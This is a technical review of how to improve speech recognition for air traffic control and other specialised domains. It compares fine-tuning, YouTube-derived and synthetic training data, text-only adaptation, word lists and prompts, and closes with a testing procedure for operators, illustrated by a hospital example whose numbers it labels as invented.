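In *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026) at the German Aerospace Center collected substitute training data from more than 2,000 hours of video of hobbyists playing controllers in online simulations. Three recognisers transcribed the speech. A language model, given each video's title and description as context, then merged the three transcripts and filtered out unrelated talk, so context helped to produce the training data.

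This left 464 hours for training. In a checked sample, the merged transcripts had error rates of 10.2% for controllers and 18.3% for pilots. A small recogniser trained only on this material had a WER of 21.1% on the ATCO2 hour, compared with 35.6% for an older model trained on a smaller set of human transcripts. The two models also differ in design, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Human transcripts also contributed indirectly, because one of the three recognisers had been trained on existing air traffic datasets.

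Synthetic speech is another option. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper-small on 72 minutes of real speech, which lowered its WER from 63.3% to 22.7%. They also tested two kinds of synthetic speech without the original recordings. Training on a computer voice reading the transcripts gave 53.9%, or 33.8% after they added radio filtering and background noise, while changing the speakers' voices in real recordings gave 24.2%. The best mixture of real and synthetic speech gave 21.6%.

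Even the purely synthetic versions depended on real recordings, which supplied the transcripts, the noise and, in the best case, the speech itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an airport with no recordings could achieve.

Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, wrote new transmissions for the airport in Daytona Beach, Florida, using its runways, taxiways and typical callsigns. Fine-tuning Whisper Large-v3 on 41 minutes of real speech lowered its word error rate (WER) from 66.8% to 26.1%, and adding 288 synthetic transmissions lowered it to 21.9%. When they trained the models with and without synthetic speech five more times, the synthetic speech lowered the WER by only 0.9 points on average and raised it in two of the five pairs.

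In the original comparison, the synthetic speech raised the number of correct runways from 61 to 66 out of 74, but lowered the number of correct callsigns from 79 to 76 out of 133. Training can cover all of an airport's runways because there are only a few, but its callsigns keep changing. A live list of callsigns might help, though Park and Yang didn't test one. Their results may overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, since neighbouring transmissions from the same conversation could be split between the training and test data.

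Chung's speech LLM, Qwen2.5-Omni, reached a word error rate of 16.7% on recordings from Czech airspace after training "with metadata". The metadata was a set of labels in the training text that marked callsigns, commands, values and speakers. The model received no live information about aircraft. The additions to its training lowered the error rate by 1.4 points, and the labels accounted for only 0.3 of those.

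### Which of these error rates are comparable?

| Remedy | Model | Test recordings | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 example transcripts in the prompt | Whisper-medium | ATCO2, 1 hour | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 190 hours | Whisper-medium | ATCO2, 1 hour | 44.6% | 17.8% |
| Training on YouTube recordings | New small model | ATCO2, 1 hour | 35.6% (older model) | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 72 minutes | Whisper-small | ATCO2, 4 hours | 63.3% | 22.7% |
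| Adding synthetic speech to those 72 minutes | Whisper-small | ATCO2, 4 hours | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 41 minutes | Whisper Large-v3 | Daytona Beach | 66.8% | 26.1% |
| Adding synthetic speech to those 41 minutes, mean of five runs | Whisper Large-v3 | Daytona Beach | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| More varied data and labelled text | Qwen2.5-Omni | Czech airspace | 18.1% | 16.7% |

Only rows with the same model and test recordings allow a fair comparison. Chung, for example, left out transmissions of fewer than four words.

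Scores on the same test may still not be fairly comparable, because researchers prepare the text differently before scoring. Piaget's fine-tuned model had a WER of 20.4% before he standardised spellings and number formats, and 17.8% afterwards. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between his model and the one trained on YouTube.

### Adapting from text alone

Text from a new domain is usually easier to get than recordings. In a speech LLM, developers can fine-tune only the language model on that text, but this often damages the connection it has learned between sound and words, according to *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* (2026). The paper instead trains the language model to restore text distorted to resemble the audio component's output. *Refining Pseudo-Audio Prompts with Speech-Text Alignment for Text-Only Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes creating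 a substitute for the missing audio, either with a synthetic voice or directly from the text's vectors.

In *Low-Resource Domain Adaptation for Speech LLMs via Text-Only Fine-Tuning* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on text alone came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning with audio on several datasets, including medical speech, without losing accuracy in the original domain. Adding a little audio can help a lot, however. In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026), text combined with less than four hours of speech matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning with ten times as much speech.

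Text-only adaptation suits vocabulary and phrasing that stay the same for months, such as a clinic's standard wording. Text contains no information about radio noise or accents, so the adaptation should help less where those cause most of the errors. It also has to be repeated whenever the vocabulary changes, whereas a word list needs only a new entry.

### Replacing the model

General-purpose recognisers are very accurate on ordinary speech. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured error rates of 2.3% to 3.2% for the five best on a mixture of requests to voice agents, parliamentary speeches and earnings calls. Those figures are little guide to accuracy on radio traffic, where Whisper's large model was hardly better than its medium one.

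A general model may seem less accurate than it is partly because of its writing style. On the hobbyists' controller speech, Whisper's large-v3-turbo model had a word error rate of 71.5%. Wüstenbecker and colleagues attribute such high rates mainly to style, since general models write "FL280" where the correct transcript has "flight level two eight zero". An operator should convert the model's output and the correct transcript to one format before deciding to retrain or replace the model.

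Replacing a fine-tuned model with a newer type of model can still help. On clean, simulated controller speech, Chung's fine-tuned speech LLM had a word error rate of 1.2%, compared with 3.1% for a fine-tuned Whisper Large-v3, though Chung used different fine-tuning methods for the two.

Strong models can also benefit from context. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested gpt-4o-transcribe on 250 aviation radio calls without fine-tuning. Giving it information about the domain significantly improved the transcripts. The error rates remained fairly high, but a language model could usually identify the speaker's aircraft and intention from the transcripts. For that purpose, further training may not be worth the cost.

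### Combining context with training

Training and context partly correct the same errors, so using both helps less than the sum of their separate benefits. Piaget's example transcripts lowered the ordinary medium model's WER by 14.2 points but the fine-tuned model's by only 1.9. An operator who measures the benefit of a prompt before fine-tuning should measure it again afterwards.

Training can also teach a model to use context. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper to follow prompts about the domain and found that fine-tuning on text alone was enough. Their text-only version lowered the word error rate on medical conversations by up to 29%.

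In *Improving Neural Biasing for Contextual Speech Recognition by Early Context Injection*, Huang, Yarmohammadi and colleagues (2024) did something similar for word lists. They froze the recogniser and trained a small added component to use the list. In some training examples they changed a name's spelling in both the transcript and the list, such as "Klein" to "Klane", so that the model could match the transcript only by using the list.

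On the harder LibriSpeech recordings with 100 distractors, the trained component had a B-WER of 5.5%, compared with 10.5% for shallow fusion and 21.8% without a list. With 1,000 distractors, the gap narrowed, with the trained component at 10.8% and shallow fusion at 11.2%. On earnings calls, with realistic lists taken from slides, press releases and participants' names, the extra training gained almost nothing over the simple bonus used in shallow fusion (24.6% compared with 24.8%).

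A language model of the new domain can make a word list safer. Thorbecke and colleagues combined the two on earnings calls, using a small language model built from transcripts of other calls:

| Context | WER | Names completely right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 59.5% |
| Word list | 16.7% | 63.5% |
| Language model | 12.9% | 61.7% |
| Both | 13.1% | 62.8% |

The list alone corrected names but caused more errors elsewhere. Adding the language model removed those extra errors and kept most of the improvement on names. An operator who cares only about overall WER would do slightly better here with the language model alone. On German recordings, the combination had a lower WER than either method alone.

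### What each remedy costs

Most of the work of fine-tuning happens before anyone uses the model. The training may not need much computing. Bagat and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor, or six with synthetic speech added. Transcription is harder to arrange, because it takes people who understand the field. After training, each recording takes no longer to process than before.

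Context adds a little processing time to every recording. Thorbecke's combination of list and language model slowed transcription by about 3%. The component that Huang and colleagues trained increased the time needed to transcribe 5.3 hours of speech from 2.6 minutes to about 3.5. A more accurate model can also be slower. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compares more than 60 systems, found that those with a large language model as decoder had the lowest average error rates in English but took longer than simpler designs.

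Both remedies need upkeep. Someone has to add new drugs to a ward's list and remove staff who have left. A fine-tuned model also goes out of date, and updating it takes new data and another round of training and testing.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other kinds of speech. Wüstenbecker and colleagues report that a general Whisper model usually transcribed the commentary for viewers in the hobbyists' videos more accurately than one fine-tuned on air traffic speech, but they don't give error rates for the commentary. An operator who has only added a bonus or a prompt can remove it and get the original model back. After fine-tuning, the operator has to keep two models and send each recording to the right one.

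### A test for operators

An operator can find out in a few days whether context is worth using:

1. Collect typical recordings and have someone who knows the field transcribe them from the audio. Correcting a draft made with the word list would favour the list.
2. Transcribe the recordings without context, take a random sample of the errors and sort them by cause.
3. Estimate the share of errors that context could correct.
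4. Transcribe the same recordings with no context, the correct context, the correct context padded with irrelevant entries, and the wrong context.
5. Repeat every run at least five times. The same prompt can help in one run and do harm in the next, as it did on Cochran and colleagues' cassettes.
6. Count errors on listed and unlisted words separately, and count the false names.

Any bonus or prompt wording should be chosen on other recordings first, or the test will make the context look too good.

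Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A hospital tests a list of drug names on recordings with 10,000 words, 500 of them on the list. Without the list, the recogniser makes 1,200 errors, a WER of 12%. The staff sort 200 of these errors:

| Cause | Errors | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name misheard | 30 | Word list |
| Noise, accents or several people talking | 90 | Fine-tuning or better microphones |
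| Ordinary word misheard in clear audio | 50 | Fine-tuning or a stronger model |
| Number or unit in the wrong format | 30 | Automatic replacement afterwards |

Drug names account for 15% of the errors in the sample, so the true share is probably between 10% and 20%. If it is 15%, a perfect list would lower the WER only to 10.2%. A list that corrected 60% of the drug names would lower it to about 10.9%. If the hospital needs a WER of 8%, a list won't be enough.

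The next table shows error counts averaged over five runs. The hospital scores the same 500 drug names in each run and counts every inserted word among the errors on other words.

| List | Errors on the 500 drug names | Errors on other words | False drug names among these | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 1,020 | 3 | 12.0% |
| This ward's drugs | 72 | 1,025 | 8 | 11.0% |
| The whole hospital's drugs | 95 | 1,065 | 45 | 11.6% |
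| Another ward's drugs | 185 | 1,105 | 84 | 12.9% |

If the total number of errors varies by no more than 30 between runs with the same list, the differences between the lists are larger than this variation. The ward's own list prevents 103 errors and the hospital-wide list prevents 40, but another ward's list adds 90.

The software may sometimes load the wrong ward's list. If it does so for a share w of recordings, the short lists save

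103 × (1 − w) − 90 × w

errors on average. This is more than 40 as long as w is below about 33%. The short lists also produce fewer false drug names than the hospital-wide one until w reaches about 49%. The hospital should therefore use the short lists unless its software picks the wrong one very often.

In the sample, noise, accents, overlapping speech and misheard ordinary words caused 140 of the 200 errors, which suggests about 840 of the full 1,200. If fine-tuning corrected a third of those, it would prevent 280 errors, nearly three times as many as the list. The hospital can start using the list now while it collects recordings for fine-tuning.

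It should then repeat the test on the fine-tuned model, using conversations that were not in the training data. A few recordings of ordinary speech from outside the ward would show whether the model has become worse at anything else.
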